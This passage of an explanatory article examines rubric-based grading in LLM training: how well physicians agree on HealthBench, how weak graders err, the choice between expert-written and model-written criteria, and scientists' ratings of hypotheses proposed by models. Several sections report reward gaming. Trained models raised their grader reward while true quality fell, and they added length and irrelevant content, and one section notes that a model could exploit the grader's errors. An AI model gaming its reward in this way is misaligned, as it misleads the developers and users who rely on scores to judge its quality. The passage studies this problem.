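F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "not met", precision is the fraction of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and recall is the fraction of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives. A grader that always answers "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scores 0.709. Physicians compared with one another score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

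This is a good result for the grader, but it covers only the 34 general criteria. Nearly all of HealthBench's other criteria each apply to only one conversation, and GPT-4.1 could be better or worse at grading those. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians on HealthBench. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers in that comparison, and models tend to grade their own mistakes leniently.

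### How often physicians disagree

Physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of the cases. Two physicians who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in 35% of cases, so the actual rate is nearly two-thirds of the rate expected by chance.

Nearly all the cases had two physicians, and when they disagree, a grader can match only one of them. Even a perfect grader would therefore agree with only about 89% of the individual verdicts (the 77.5% where the physicians agree plus half of the 22.5% where they don't), compared with 77% for the grader that always answers "met".

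Some physicians are stricter than others, but this explains little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case. Some of that may be inconsistency by individual physicians, but the amount is unknown because none of them judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists judged the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time.

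Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where the conversation was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. Like the invoice without a rounding rule, the incomplete conversations left each reader to fill in the gap. But missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the conversations were more complete.

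Other medical tasks produce similar disagreement. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites ER-Reason, a benchmark of emergency-department cases in which physicians gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time.

*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice on a patient's care, documentation and medical research. Three or more physicians wrote the criteria for each example and settled their differences over three phases. This should remove criteria that only one physician would defend, but physicians may still disagree about how to apply the rest. In HealthBench, physicians had agreed that the 34 general criteria were important but still disagreed about whether answers met them. OpenAI also picked examples that were difficult for its own current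 models, which may disadvantage those models in comparisons with other companies' models.

### When the grader misapplies the criteria

A loop based on a rubric can go wrong because the grader misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on medical and scientific questions, using scores against a rubric for each question as the reward. GPT-4o-mini was the grader in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its scores were not used in training.

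Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. GPT-4o-mini's errors built up during training. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that each grader newly marked as met. The share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

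Training with the weak grader eventually lowered the model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the reward kept rising. With the strong grader, the score reached 31.6% and was still improving at the end.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In about a third of the cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one, such as a drug's name without its dose. Experts could prevent many of these errors by putting only one requirement in each criterion. In other cases, the grader gave credit when the answer only implied the required claim, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim.

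### When the criteria leave something out

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when it had the criteria, but without them it preferred the answers from before training on 78.4%.

Training had made the answers longer and less relevant. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. This is probably because about 90% of the points in the grading criteria rewarded an answer for including something. Experts can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might add.

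No physician confirmed that the earlier answers were better. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, not on overall quality. The criteria were also generated automatically, and experts might have included more penalties. But HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of the points given for things an answer should contain. The result was similar when the panel used those criteria.

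Criteria that a model writes from the question alone can have much simpler gaps. In an example from *RubricArmor* (2026), the criteria checked only whether an answer named the right capital, so an answer that did this got full marks despite another factual error.

### Expert-written and model-written criteria

Two groups have trained models with criteria from different authors and compared the results on HealthBench. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, trained another small model on 7,034 medical questions from real users. Their starting models and graders differed, so scores are comparable only within each study:

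| Study | Author of the criteria | What experts supplied | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | physicians | the criteria themselves | 34.8% |
| | a model | reference answers | 35.9% |
| | a model | nothing | 32.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues | a model | which of two answers physicians preferred | 46.9% |
| | a model, with physicians' revisions | preferences and corrections | 51.0% |
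| | a model | 119 general principles | 51.1% |

In both studies, the best model-written criteria did as well as those that physicians had written or revised, but the model had expert material to work from. Gunjal and colleagues gave it a reference answer to each question, presumably the physician-approved answer that comes with HealthBench. Lyu and colleagues gave it a set of principles drawn from the criteria that physicians had already revised. One principle is that answers about cases that could be urgent should use calm language, list the next steps in order, and say when to seek emergency care.

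Even the first drafts of the criteria in *ClinAlign* drew on physicians' judgement. Three physicians compared two answers to each question, and GPT-5.1 received the majority's choice as input before drafting the criteria. All three agreed on only 55.2% of the questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. The physicians' choices matched those of ordinary users 60% to 64% of the time, so user ratings would have been a poor substitute.

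The physicians' revisions raised the HealthBench score by 4.1 points. Their part of the work took about 632 hours and cost $15,173, or roughly five minutes and $2 per question, which is cheap for a resource that other people can reuse. But on a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model trained on the revised criteria scored 81.7%, lower than the 85.3% for the model trained on the unrevised drafts.

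The evidence that models need expert material is weaker than the table suggests. In another experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, with slightly more training data, criteria that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, almost the same as the score with the physicians' criteria. A current model may already contain most of the information that a reference answer would add. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini both to assign rewards and to score the final answers, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors would have scored higher than it should have.

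Models seem to have particular trouble writing penalties, the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the penalties a model had written, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's most serious mistakes often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. Penalties were scarce in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, so an expert with little time might do best to write those and leave the other criteria to a model.

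Expert criteria don't guarantee a large improvement either. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on criteria that experts had prepared for instruction-following. Its average score on 81 test prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. This probably overstates the gain, because the higher score comes from whichever of ten versions of the model did best on those same prompts.

### Scientists' ratings of research ideas

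Physicians can say what an answer about chest pain should contain, but it is much harder to write down in advance what makes a research idea good. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore asked scientists to rate ideas directly.

The study started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each one, a model extracted the research puzzle and its background, and a filter removed cases that revealed the paper's own hypothesis. Then 26 language models proposed new hypotheses, and each author received five about their own paper. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt the idea.

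Three models then rated the hypotheses with the same instructions and scale. Their ratings correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 on any measure, which means they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale and rarely used the extremes, even when the instructions encouraged them to.

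Bao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on the scientists' ratings. For each pair of hypotheses that one scientist had rated, the model gives each hypothesis a score *r*, and the probability that the scientist prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, for example, the probability is 69%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the scientists' actual preferences, with more weight on large differences in rating. The table shows how often different judges picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher, where guessing would give 50%:

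| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |

The figures below 50% probably come from ties, since a judge that gives both ideas the same score can't pick the right one. Bao and colleagues report an average gain of 14 percentage points over the strongest existing methods, but those methods rate each idea separately. Compared with o4-mini's direct choices, the gain for biology is only 3 to 8 points. However, those choices were unreliable, because they changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

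Bao and colleagues used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions as a baseline for human agreement. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed 61% of the time. The trained model exceeds this rate, but the comparison is rough because judging finished papers is a different task from judging ideas about one's own research.

The weak agreement here contrasts with GPT-4.1's results on HealthBench, most likely because the HealthBench grader had specific criteria, while the judges of research ideas had general ones such as novelty. Gunjal and colleagues likewise got worse results when they replaced the criteria for each question with a fixed general list. The scientists also knew things about their projects that the judges had no access to, such as which experiments had already failed. All three judges were models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

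A model trained on these ratings also learns the scientists' biases. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, even when the rated quality was the same, and considered such ideas more likely to be true. Bao and colleagues did not test whether any of the hypotheses were true, so the trained model predicts scientists' opinions. Those opinions change as a field develops, so the model would need new ratings.
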